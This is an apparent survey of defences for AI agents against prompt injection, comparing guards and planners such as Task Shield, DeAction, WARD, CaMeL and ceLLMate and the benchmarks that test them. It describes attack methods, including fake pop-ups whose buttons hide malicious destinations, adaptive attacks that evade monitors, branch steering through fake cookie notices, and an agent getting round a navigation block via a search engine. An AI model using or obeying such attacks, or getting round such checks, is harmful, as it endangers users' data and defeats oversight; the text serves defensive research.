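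They also found faults in how AgentDojo measures utility. Some attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill, so the task becomes impossible even if the agent ignores the attack. Other tasks have checks that are too strict. In one, the agent must send a summary to a colleague, and the check fails if the colleague receives any other message. Fixing such faults raised an undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Part of Task Shield's apparent gain in utility, from 50.1% to 69.8%, may therefore come from preventing extra actions that fail these checks rather than from completing more of what users wanted.

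Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defense fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. This weakens the most impressive of the later results for Task Shield, although rejecting an attacker's tool is still the right response. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend dropping Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent as measures of security, but keeping a corrected version of AgentDojo with stronger attacks.

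Ji and colleagues partly defend the use of fixed attacks, arguing that real attackers usually have limited resources and know little about the system they target. Ma and colleagues' results make this less reassuring, because their adaptive attacks needed only six rounds of revision and information about which attempts had succeeded. These attacks raised attack success against PIGuard from zero to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini. Attack success against Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own sanitizer rose from zero to 30.0% on Slack once they added stronger attacks, including adaptive ones.

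Ji and colleagues also tested Task Shield against an adaptive attack, which raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 5.4%. That is still low, but they describe the experiment as preliminary and did not optimise the attack, so a persistent attacker could probably succeed more often.

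## DeAction: checking each action against the user's task

Task Shield checks calls to named tools, but an agent that operates a computer through its screen proposes actions such as a click at a pair of coordinates. A guard has to work out what the click would do before it can judge whether the click helps the user. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a guard for such agents. DeAction examines each action before the agent carries it out. If it rejects an action, it explains why so that the agent can try a different one.

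### What the guard sees

In the notation of the first section, DeAction computes

$$G(g, \tilde h_t, s_t, a_t) \in \{\text{approve}, \text{reject}\}$$

where $g$ is the user's request, $\tilde h_t$ a written summary of the earlier steps, $s_t$ the current screenshot and $a_t$ the proposed action. It does not use the agent's reasoning, so developers can add it to any agent that works this way.

Unlike Chrome's critic, DeAction receives the page, which helps it interpret actions such as a click on a button marked "Save" but also exposes it to any text an attacker has placed there.

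Ning and colleagues call an action aligned if the agent is acting on the user's instruction rather than on instructions it found while working, the action has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and it plausibly contributes to the task, even if only indirectly. An aligned action can still be slow, exploratory or unsuccessful.

This definition covers mistakes as well as attacks. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a video, and the agent then deletes the video to tidy up. No attacker is involved, but the action breaks the second condition.

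### From fast check to feedback

A language model first makes a fast check, approving only actions that obviously serve the task, such as opening the email program when the user wants to send an email. In live tests, this check approved 45% of actions, in 3.2 seconds on average. Every other action goes to a slower analysis, in which a model:

1. looks for planted instructions in the screenshot
2. works out what the action does, such as which button a click would hit
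3. predicts what would happen next
4. judges whether the action and its likely outcome fit the user's request

If the model rejects the action, the agent receives this analysis and proposes a new action, which goes through the same checks. The agent gets up to three rounds of correction. In the GitLab example, an agent misled by the issue's description might click on the profile settings. The guard should detect that this doesn't help post a comment, and its feedback could send the agent back to the comment box.

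After each step, another model compares the screenshots taken before and after it and writes a summary for the history. A summary takes 41 tokens on average, while a screenshot takes more than 1,000. Using summaries instead of old screenshots cut the guard's time per step from 18 to 11 seconds and made it more accurate.

The guard's prompt includes one blunt rule: any interaction with random advertisements or pop-ups is off-task, even an attempt to close them.

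### Detection on recorded actions

To measure accuracy, Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, a set of 2,264 actions from 558 recorded tasks. Three people labelled each action, and their agreement was high (0.84 out of 1). They labelled 1,000 actions as misaligned, and 562 of those followed planted instructions. The attacks that planted these instructions came from four existing benchmarks, and the researchers kept only runs in which the attack succeeded.

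Agents rarely make harmful mistakes on their own, so most examples of such mistakes are synthetic. For each one, a model chose a plausible mistake, an agent carried it out, and the researchers inserted it into a normal run.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged actions that were misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned actions that the guard flagged.

| Model running the guard | DeAction precision | DeAction recall | Task Shield precision | Task Shield recall |
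|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 89.9% | 76.8% | 61.3% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 74.0% | 59.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 73.4% | 86.4% | 51.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.1% | 63.3% | 50.6% | 69.0% |

With two of the models, Task Shield's precision was only slightly higher than the 44% a guard would get by flagging everything. The comparison is a little unfair to Task Shield, because Ning and colleagues adapted it to screenshots and used only the half that checks the agent's actions.

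DeAction's precision also depends heavily on the model. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of aligned actions with GPT-5.1 Thinking but about 25% with GPT-5.1 Instant. Ning and colleagues chose Instant for their live tests as the best balance of cost and performance.

DeAction caught attacks more often than mistakes. It flagged 90% of actions that followed planted instructions, 74% of harmful mistakes and 68% of irrelevant actions. One attack it missed resembled the download instructions that the user had asked the agent to follow. Some of its other errors came from misreading the screen. For instance, it rejected a correct click because it matched the coordinates to the wrong menu.

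### Attack success and utility in live tests

Ning and colleagues ran the live tests on 50 tasks from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark of injections against computer-use agents, choosing those on which attacks had succeeded most often. They also ran desktop tasks from OSWorld, which contains no attacks. Each cell gives the rate without DeAction, then with it.

| Agent | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | OSWorld tasks completed |
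|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

DeAction cut attack success by at least 90% for every agent. *When Actions Go Off-Task* tested other defences only on OpenCUA-72B, where a warning in the prompt left attack success at 24% and Task Shield left it at 22%. The paper's ICML abstract gives a smaller reduction of over 75%. That figure would fit a version of DeAction that uses smaller models for the fast check and the summaries, and that left attack success at 8% with all three agents.

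The OSWorld results suggest little or no loss of utility. They cannot show a gain, because the undefended scores came from a public leaderboard, not from new runs.

DeAction often intervened even when there was no attack, flagging 15.9% of steps on OSWorld compared with 17.8% on RedTeamCUA. Some of the OSWorld flags must have caught real mistakes, but many were probably false alarms, given how often GPT-5.1 Instant flagged aligned actions on MisActBench. The false alarms did little damage because the agent could try again, and about three quarters of flagged steps on OSWorld ended with an action the guard accepted. The guard took about a quarter of the time per step (7.2 of 28.1 seconds).

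DeAction was less accurate on data its developers didn't create. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested it on 324 actions from tasks with no attacker, which it had to classify as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. An unsafe action might delete a user's whole browsing history when the user had only asked to clear YouTube's. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeAction classified 58% of the actions correctly, compared with 84% on MisActBench, and it labelled only 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe.

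The 21% understates how well DeAction did, partly because choosing among three labels is harder than choosing between two. Its other scores also imply that it labeled most of the remaining unsafe actions "unrelated", which would still have blocked them. But it seems to have allowed roughly a quarter of all unsafe actions, which leaves a lot of risk.

### AdaptiveVPI: buttons that hide where they lead

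None of these tests included an attacker who adapts to DeAction. In November, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) published one that did, in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, has 360 test pages based on ten real websites. Each page shows a pop-up that resembles a routine notice, such as a request to sign in. The pop-up's button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls, and this destination appears in the page's code but not on the screen.

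The tests covered two kinds of agent. A screenshot-only agent uses just the image to choose where to click, while a browser-use agent also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack counts as a compromise if the agent requests the attacker's file, types into the fake sign-in form or grants a permission before the defence intervenes. The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and can make up to ten attempts per page.

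| | Browser-use agent | Screenshot-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise without a guard, fixed attacks | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Compromise with DeAction, fixed attacks | 70.4% | 60.9% |
| Compromise with DeAction, adaptive attacks | 74.1% | 88.3% |
| Harmless runs with a false alarm | 43 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Against fixed attacks, DeAction stopped about a fifth of the compromises for the browser-use agent and a third for the screenshot-only agent. Adaptive attacks removed most of that benefit for the screenshot-only agent but made little difference for the browser-use agent. Of the 11 defences tested on the browser-use agent, DeAction had the lowest compromise rate under adaptive attacks, compared with an average of 92% across all 11.

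Some defences that were much stronger than DeAction against fixed attacks became far less effective when the attacker adapted. With SnapGuard, a detector that reads screenshots, the browser-use agent's compromise rate was 15.9% under fixed attacks but 80.6% under adaptive ones.

The harmless runs used the same ten websites. Half of the runs had an ordinary cookie banner and half had no pop-up. DeAction's rule against touching pop-ups may explain some of the false alarms, but not all of them. Only 30 of the browser-use agent's 60 runs had a banner, so at least 13 of its 43 false alarms came from pages with no pop-up.

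The rate of 43 in 60 may reflect much the same behaviour as the OSWorld results, even though DeAction hardly affected utility there. DeAction flagged 16% of steps on OSWorld, and the browser-use agent could take up to eight steps per run. If flags were independent, a guard with that flag rate would raise at least one alarm in about 75% of eight-step runs. That is tolerable when the agent can try again, but very disruptive when an alarm ends the task.

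### Why a relevant click can still be dangerous

DeAction is good at rejecting actions unrelated to the user's task. In AdaptiveVPI, it blocked some clicks on offers of notifications or browser extensions because the user had not asked for either. But signing in to a travel site is a reasonable step towards booking a hotel, so DeAction can interpret a sign-in click correctly, judge it relevant and still approve an attack.

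A more capable model would not fully solve this. Suppose two pages look identical, but a button on one opens the site's real sign-in form and the same button on the other opens an attacker's copy. The guard receives the same request, history, screenshot and click in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. Approving both clicks lets the attack through, while rejecting both prevents the user from signing in.

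If an attack needs a second step on the attacker's page, DeAction can still block that step after allowing the first. Under adaptive attacks on the browser-use agent, the compromise rate was only 43.3% when the final step was granting a permission, which DeAction rejected more often than typing into a form. A download has no second step to check, because the first click starts it.

A guard that received a link's address from the browser, as well as the screenshot, could tell the two sign-in buttons apart, but it would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar address was legitimate. Chrome already makes a similar decision when it vets a new origin before opening a page. OpenAI's Safe Url would help less here because it checks URLs for information from the conversation, and a link to a malicious file might contain none.

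### Limits of the AdaptiveVPI test

The rates in AdaptiveVPI are not a fair estimate of DeAction's best performance, because Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, as both the agent and the guard. Ning and colleagues had used GPT-5.1 Instant as the guard in their live tests, and found that the analysis step needs a strong model. Replacing GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 mini in that step alone cut accuracy on part of MisActBench from 84.5% to 77.7%.

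A stronger guard might also have followed its instructions better. Strictly applying the rule against interacting with pop-ups would have blocked nearly all of these attacks, but also every genuine sign-in notice.

The small model is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the same guard did much better on pop-ups that state their malicious aim openly, taken from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench. DeAction cut compromise of the browser-use agent from 35.1% to zero. For the screenshot-only agent, it cut compromise on download pages from 82.7% to 32.7%.

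Most of the defended runs were also replays. For guards and detectors, the researchers recorded the agent without a defence, ran the defence on the recording and stopped at the first alarm. DeAction's feedback therefore never reached the agent. This overstates how much false alarms would reduce task completion in use, since a live agent could have revised its action and finished the task. It could also understate the compromise rates, because a live agent might propose the malicious click again and get it past the guard on the second or third try.

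Changing the agent's model would not have offered much protection. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had worked against Qwen3-VL-8B with DeAction running and tested them, unchanged, on two other agents with the same defense, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The pages compromised these agents 87–95% of the time. These rates cover only pages that had already worked against Qwen3-VL-8B.

### WARD: retraining a detector, and what it costs

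Another approach is to check the page instead of the action. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to detect whether a page contains an injection, using its text, its screenshot and the user's request. WARD doesn't need the agent's proposed action, so it can run while the agent is still choosing one. It takes about 2.4 seconds per step, less than any agent in their speed tests, so it adds no delay.

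Cao and colleagues began training their detector, WARD, on about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. They then added attacks on the detector, and finally trained it against a model that repeatedly tried new ways to evade it. In their tests on VPI-Bench, no attack succeeded with WARD in place. On WebArena's ordinary tasks, it raised a false alarm on about 0.25% of steps. Adaptive attacks evaded it on 3–6% of test samples, with up to ten attempts per sample.

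Unlike most detectors, WARD had already faced adaptive attackers, but even the fixed attacks in AdaptiveVPI got past it almost every time. With the larger version of WARD, attacks compromised the browser-use agent 87.0% of the time and the screenshot-only agent 91.5% of the time, within about two percentage points of the rates with no defence. The same detector stopped every attack in the VPI-Bench tests, so it probably failed here because the attacks' aim was hidden, not because of adaptation as such. Reading the page's code did not help, perhaps because WARD keeps only the text and element names, which would leave out link addresses.

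Zhang and colleagues then retrained the larger version on their own attack pages and tested it on fixed attacks and on harmless pop-ups. The harmless pop-ups had the same design but showed a legitimate notice and did not lead anywhere malicious.

| | Browser-use agent | Screenshot-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, original WARD | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| Compromise, retrained WARD | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, original WARD | 1.1% | 1.1% |
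| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, retrained WARD | 76.7% | 38.9% |

Retraining stopped every attack, but the detector seems to have learned largely to distrust pop-ups. False alarms on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench rose from zero to more than 40%, even though the detector had not trained on those designs. Real websites often show pop-ups, so a user would have to approve many of them by hand or put up with an agent that keeps stopping. The 0% attack success rate was also measured on fixed attacks, so it is weak evidence of how the retrained detector would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

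Guards for agents that use named tools face the same trade-off. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that examines the text influencing a pending tool call and can cancel the call. On 200 test inputs, it cut attack success from 16% to zero, but utility fell from 60% to 28%. A separate experiment suggests that utility fell because AgentWatcher also flags actions the user has authorised. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 24 unauthorised actions and all 24 authorised ones.

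## CaMeL for computer use: planning before seeing the screen

Task Shield and DeAction check actions proposed by a model that may already have read the attacker's text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, sets the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted content. It builds on the planner and quarantined reader from the first section and adds rules on where each piece of data may go.

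### The original CaMeL

CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example that tells Bob about a meeting:

1. Read the messages in the channel "general".
2. Ask the quarantined reader to extract Bob's email address from them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A stranger's message in the channel cannot add a fourth step, because the planner never reads the channel. But the message could make the reader return the stranger's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the intended message to the stranger.

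CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy could block messages to an address taken from a public channel, or emails that would send a confidential document to someone who has no right to read it.

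*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used a little under three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. No attack within its threat model succeeded, but the threat model excludes attacks that only affect text, such as a misleading summary. CaMeL's developers showed that private information can also leak indirectly, for example through whether the program stops with an error.

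AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan nearly all of its tasks in advance. In *AgentDyn*, every task requires some replanning, such as when a checkout page requires the user to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while an undefended GPT-4o completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this means little because the agent completed no tasks. Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

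The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each running CaMeL without any policies, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent included the summary, which contained planted text, in its request to the next agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent also emailed the data to an outsider. Such failures were rare on their benchmark, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Sending untrusted data between agents through a separate channel reduced the rate to zero.

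### A plan with branches for every screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. CaMeL seems poorly suited to these agents because they normally look at the screen before every action, while its planner has to plan before seeing the screen. The planner therefore has no information about whether the browser is open, which page it shows or whether a cookie notice covers the button the agent needs to click.

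Their solution is for the planner to write down in advance what to do in each case. The number of possible screens is practically unlimited, but they argue that the situations an agent might face at any given step are predictable enough to list. Their planning method, NOVA, organises the program around three operations:

1. **Observe:** a quarantined vision model describes the screen, or the program reads the text and elements of the page.
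2. **Verify:** another quarantined model compares this description with a statement the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible". It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter chooses the matching branch.
3. **Act:** the vision model receives a description of a target, such as "the button that posts a comment", and returns its coordinates. The program then clicks there.

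The planner writes the calls to these models but never receives their answers. In the notation of the first section, the planner $P$ produces a plan $\Pi$ from the user's goal alone:

$$\Pi = P(g), \qquad a_t = \Pi(r_1, \dots, r_t), \qquad r_i = Q(q_i, o_i)$$

$Q$ stands for the quarantined models and $q_i$ for the plan's question at that point. A stranger's text is part of $o_i$, so it can change the answers $r_i$ but not $\Pi$.

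In the GitLab example, the plan might have the agent check whether the issue is open, dismiss any cookie notice, find the comment box, type the comment and click the button to post it. But if a sign-in page appears, the agent can continue only if the planner has already written a branch for it.

Covering these possibilities makes the plans long:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic prompt | Computer use, NOVA |
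|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't run in a given run of the task, but they are still worth writing. When the vision model was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model for operating computers, NOVA solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, while the basic prompt solved 11.

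Much of this improvement comes from routines that Foerster and colleagues put in the planner's prompt, such as those for handling cookie notices, checking whether a browser is open and recovering from a failed click. They developed these routines by studying which plans succeeded on OSWorld, the benchmark they also used to evaluate the system. The system may therefore do less well on applications and websites unlike those in OSWorld.

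Someone can also inspect a complete plan before anything happens, although few users would want to review 213 lines of code with 40 branches. Software can do some of this review, at least for named tools. CaMeLoT, for example, converts an ordinary CaMeL program into a model of every path it could take and checks each path against a set of rules. A rule could require the agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a counterexample and can repair the plan before any tool runs.

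The split can also protect privacy. A company's model can do the planning without receiving any screenshots, while a smaller model on the user's own machine reads the screen.

### How much utility survives

Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves smaller models by up to 19%. Both figures depend on giving the protected agent several attempts.

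Three undefended agents first attempted the OSWorld tasks, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. The protected version of each agent then attempted the tasks that its undefended version had solved. In the protected versions, GPT-5 was the planner and the original agent's model was the vision model.

| Vision model | Solved without the defence | Solved with it on the first attempt | Solved with it within five attempts |
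|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |

On a single attempt, the agent with Claude kept only 28% of what it could do before. Allowing five attempts reasonably measures what the planner can do, but it doesn't reflect everyday use well, because a benchmark resets the computer after each failure and reports which attempt worked. On a user's own computer, a failed attempt may already have changed a file or sent a message.

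The undefended agents also had a low limit on steps. Claude scored 37.7% on OSWorld with 15 steps, but its published score with 50 steps was 58.1%, so solving 57% of the tasks it solved here doesn't mean matching 57% of its full ability. On the other hand, the test included only tasks the undefended agent had solved, so the protected agent got no credit for solving any others.

The 19% improvement is UI-TARS's rise from 24.4% to 29.0% on the whole benchmark. This compares three attempts with the defence to one without it. Counting only first attempts, the protected agent solved 51 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically, and the undefended agent solved 60. Only the protected agent had GPT-5 to plan for it.

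The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. On the same 60 tasks, the three vision models' success rates after five attempts were within 3.3 percentage points of one another. When Foerster and colleagues tested nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10 and the others solved four to six each. The researchers expect better planners to raise utility without weakening the security argument. That seems likely, but progress may be uneven, since GPT-5.1 solved only half as many of these tasks as the older GPT-5.

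A less rigid design, based on a system called Fides, has the planner write one step at a time and lets it see yes-or-no answers about the screen. It solved 33% of the 60 UI-TARS tasks on the first attempt and 67% within five attempts. The fixed plan solved about as many within five. But the Fides-based design used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for the fixed plan. Yes-or-no answers also let some information about the screen reach the planner, so the system limits how many times the planner can use each one.

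### Planted instructions

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares four authors with the first paper, tested the design against 51 injections from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. None succeeded. As with masking, this result is expected from the design, because the planner never reads the injections.

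There is less evidence on attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences outside the model need adaptive tests, but they tested only Progent and left CaMeL for future work. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL against adaptive attacks, but on agents with named tools. For computer use, the most informative attacks leave the plan unchanged and target the answers it relies on.

### Branch steering

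Foerster and colleagues call these attacks branch steering. Misleading content on the screen causes a quarantined model to return a false answer. The agent then clicks the wrong target or takes a dangerous branch already in its plan. The attacker does not need to give the agent any instructions.

A plan for browsing the web usually includes a branch for accepting cookies. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the vision model may misidentify it as one and return its coordinates. The agent then clicks the advertisement, as its plan specifies, and ends up on the attacker's website.

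The original CaMeL has a version of this problem too. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that untrusted data can affect which of a program's existing branches runs, although it cannot add new ones. But the average AgentDojo plan has only about two branches that depend on a model's answer, while the average NOVA plan has 24. These extra branches help the agent cope with unexpected screens, but they also give an attacker more decisions to influence.

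Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. That is a lot to assume for a payment or an unusual office task, but less so for cookie notices, which almost every browsing plan must handle. Detailed guidance in the planner's prompt makes plans more alike, so the routines that improved utility also make the agent easier to predict.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark for these attacks, STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers, warehouse logistics and adjusting doses of medicine. They used GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS as the vision model. On the cases that ordinary computer-use agents could also run, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the design by Foerster and colleagues, and 94.4% of the time against a reactive agent based on UI-TARS. Planning in advance provided almost no protection on this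 benchmark. Because STEER-Bench was built to exploit this weakness, the 89.5% is a poor estimate of how often an agent would meet such an attack. A stronger vision model might also be harder to fool.

### Why a fixed plan does not fix what a click means

When a CaMeL program for named tools contains no call to "send money", the agent cannot send money. A program made of clicks doesn't provide this assurance, because the same operation can have different effects. On a GitLab issue, for example, the agent would post a comment or close the issue with the same operation, a click at a pair of coordinates.

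Suppose the plan contains the description $d$, "the button that posts a comment". At that step, the vision model looks at the screen $s$ and returns coordinates $c$, and the click has some effect $e$:

$$c = Q(d, s), \qquad e = E(s, c)$$

$E$ represents how the application responds to a click. The planner fixed $d$, but the coordinates and the effect depend on a screen it has never seen, and a stranger may have written part of that screen. The plan therefore guarantees that the agent will click at this step, but not that the click will post a comment. A model that the attacker may have misled has to ground the action, meaning tie it to a known operation.

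CaMeL's policies do not solve this problem. A policy for sending email can check whether the recipient's address came from the user, because the call has a field for the recipient. A click specifies only two coordinates, which always come from the untrusted vision model. A policy that rejected untrusted coordinates would block every click, while one that accepted them could not distinguish a click that comments from one that deletes. Foerster and colleagues left policies out of their system for this reason.

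They do not treat all attacks as equally easy, however. The harm depends on which steps the plan already contains and how many answers the attacker has to falsify:

| Attacker's aim | What the plan must already contain | False answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's website | A search for a predictable element, such as a cookie notice | One |
| Make the user's task fail | A search for something to click | One |
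| Misdirect a payment or a form | A step that pays or submits | At least two that fit together |
| Steal data | A step that reads the data and another that sends it | At least two |

This is an advantage over a reactive agent, because a single planted instruction can make a reactive agent take as many new steps as the attacker wants. To make the GitLab user's profile public, an attacker would have to redirect several clicks in the right order within a plan for posting one comment.

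Foerster and colleagues say that no attack can achieve one further aim, adding an action that is absent from the plan. This is true of the plan's own operations, such as clicking and typing, but not of their effects on a website, because a planned click on the wrong button can do something the plan didn't account for.

One set of STEER-Bench results may reflect this difference. In its nine cases, planted content tries to introduce an action from outside the plan. The design should prevent this, but the attacks succeeded 89% of the time. Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful when a harmful request reaches a website or tool, so planned clicks on the wrong targets may have sent these requests.

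### Checking the vision model's answers

Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false answers with redundancy, an old method from fault-tolerant computing. If two independent components should agree but do not, one is probably wrong. Their system uses a second model to check each answer from the vision model, and stops the task if it detects signs of an attack.

One check, DOM consistency, compares the vision model's proposed target with the page's underlying elements. Those elements may show, for example, that an apparent cookie notice is inside an advertisement. The other check, multi-modal consensus, gives a different company's model the screenshot, the plan's instruction and the vision model's answer. An attack designed to fool one model is less likely to fool another, but this is not guaranteed.

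| Check | Fake cookie notices caught | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DOM consistency | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Multi-modal consensus | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The two detection rates do not show which check is better, because the second was tested against a more advanced attack. They are also rough estimates from only ten runs each, and may be too high. Foerster and colleagues explain that some of the attacks failed because the plan happened to search only for buttons, and the fake notice did not contain a real one. The plan's wording, rather than the second model, would have stopped those attacks. The researchers suggest making such narrow searches a deliberate part of the defence.

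False alarms were concentrated in the browser. Each check raised a false alarm on three of the eight Chrome tasks within five attempts, nearly always because it mistook a genuine cookie notice for a fake. This happened even though the checking models were told to look specifically for attacks in advertising banners. Telling them to look for a wider range of attacks would probably have produced more false alarms.

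In a demonstration on one web page, an image altered to mislead the vision model got past both checks, even with settings that heavily favoured security over utility. The vision model returned the wrong target and a plausible reason for choosing it, so its answer appeared to fit the instruction. DeAction has the same difficulty with a sign-in button that leads somewhere malicious.

The checks are also expensive. Running 17 tasks with up to five attempts each cost $5.40 with the planner and vision model alone, $11.57 with DOM consistency and $18.37 with multi-modal consensus. These figures exclude the cost of the vision model, which ran locally. More than tripling the cost to catch about half of one kind of attack is poor value, especially since the checks also interrupt harmless tasks.

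Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence against branch steering that relies on the screen will be probabilistic. A firmer limit requires information about what a click does. COBRA gets this information from the requests the browser sends to a website, and restricts in advance which requests each branch of the plan can make.

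## ceLLMate and COBRA: permissions based on what a website request does

When someone clicks a button on a web page, the browser usually sends the site's server a request in HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to communicate. A request has a method, an address and sometimes a body with further details. GET usually fetches a page, while POST usually submits data. On Amazon, opening the cart and placing an order can each take one click, but opening the cart sends a GET request to the cart's address, while ordering sends a POST request to an address for placing orders.

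A rule about clicks can't make this distinction, because the same click can have different effects on different screens. Rules about other browser actions can fail too. In *ceLLMate*, Luoxi Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from navigating directly to an unrelated site, but it got around this by using the search engine DuckDuckGo. An agent can reach the same page in too many ways to list, but each normally ends in a request to a server.

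ceLLMate, first published in December 2025, and COBRA, from October 2026, both check these requests. They are not independent projects, since COBRA uses a modified version of ceLLMate's software and the two papers share an author.

### ceLLMate's map from requests to actions

ceLLMate is a Chrome extension that works with any browser agent. It relies on a file called an agent sitemap, which lists a site's security-relevant requests and gives each one a name. Part of the map for Amazon looks like this:

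| Method | Address | Named action |
|---|---|---|
| GET | The cart page | ViewCart |
| POST | The cart | UpdateCart |
| POST | The order step of the checkout | PlaceOrder |

Each entry has a plain-English description and can specify where to find important values, such as the order's total. Policies allow named actions, forbid them, or allow them under a condition. For example, one policy allows ViewCart, and another allows PlaceOrder if the total is no more than a given amount.

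Meng and colleagues expect each site's developers to write the map and publish it at a standard address, and compare the work to documenting an API. Developers, a company's administrators, or trusted volunteers like those who maintain ad-blocker lists could write the policies. The researchers mapped 51 GitLab project operations by hand, which was easier because GitLab's code already links each address to the function that handles it. Each map needs updating as its site changes. If a map is wrong or incomplete, the agent is left with whatever protection it already had.

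### Choosing permissions for a task

Most users won't write policies, so a language model chooses them in two steps. It first works out from the user's request which sites the agent needs. Then, for each site, it picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish the task and fills in any amounts. For a request to view an Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50, the model should pick the policy for viewing the cart and the one for placing an order, with a limit of $50.

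The model receives only the user's request and the published policies, so a planted review cannot influence its choice. The user can then check and change the policies before the agent starts. After that, only the user can change the permissions.

This process needs a precise request from the user. ceLLMate rejects "purchase a coffee maker" because the request doesn't name a site. It also doesn't support requests to follow whatever instructions a page contains, which Task Shield had trouble with too.

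On 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, three models each chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category. Filling in values was harder. On the 32 shopping tasks that required a value, the models got both the policies and the values right 81–97% of the time. Some errors granted unnecessary permissions, while others omitted permissions the agent needed. In one case, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart, apparently because the task mentioned a price limit.

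These scores are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the tasks to make them achievable and add realistic details. Asking the user to confirm the policies should catch some errors, but only if the user notices an unnecessary permission in the list.

### Checking requests in the browser

The extension turns the chosen policies into a lookup table and checks every HTTP request before it leaves the browser. Some conditions depend on information that isn't in the request. For instance, Amazon's cart total appears only on the page, so ceLLMate reads it from the element specified in the sitemap and stores it until the agent places the order.

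An agent might change the quantity and place the order before the displayed total updates. To reduce this risk, a small program between the agent and the browser slows down rapid changes. A $50 limit per order would still let the agent place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one.

The checks add little delay. Eleven page navigations on GitLab took 13.9 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.9 seconds with a map of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with 300 entries, increases of 7% and 15%. Agents usually spend much longer waiting for their model than for pages to load. The extension used about 25 MB of memory.

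### Twelve attacks on GitLab

To test ceLLMate's security, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that directly carry out WASP's attacker goals on GitLab. This simulates an agent that the attacker fully controls, so the result doesn't depend on how readily a particular model follows planted instructions. The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it, and the policies allowed the agent only to read and write issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, including the one from the GitLab example that makes the user's profile public.

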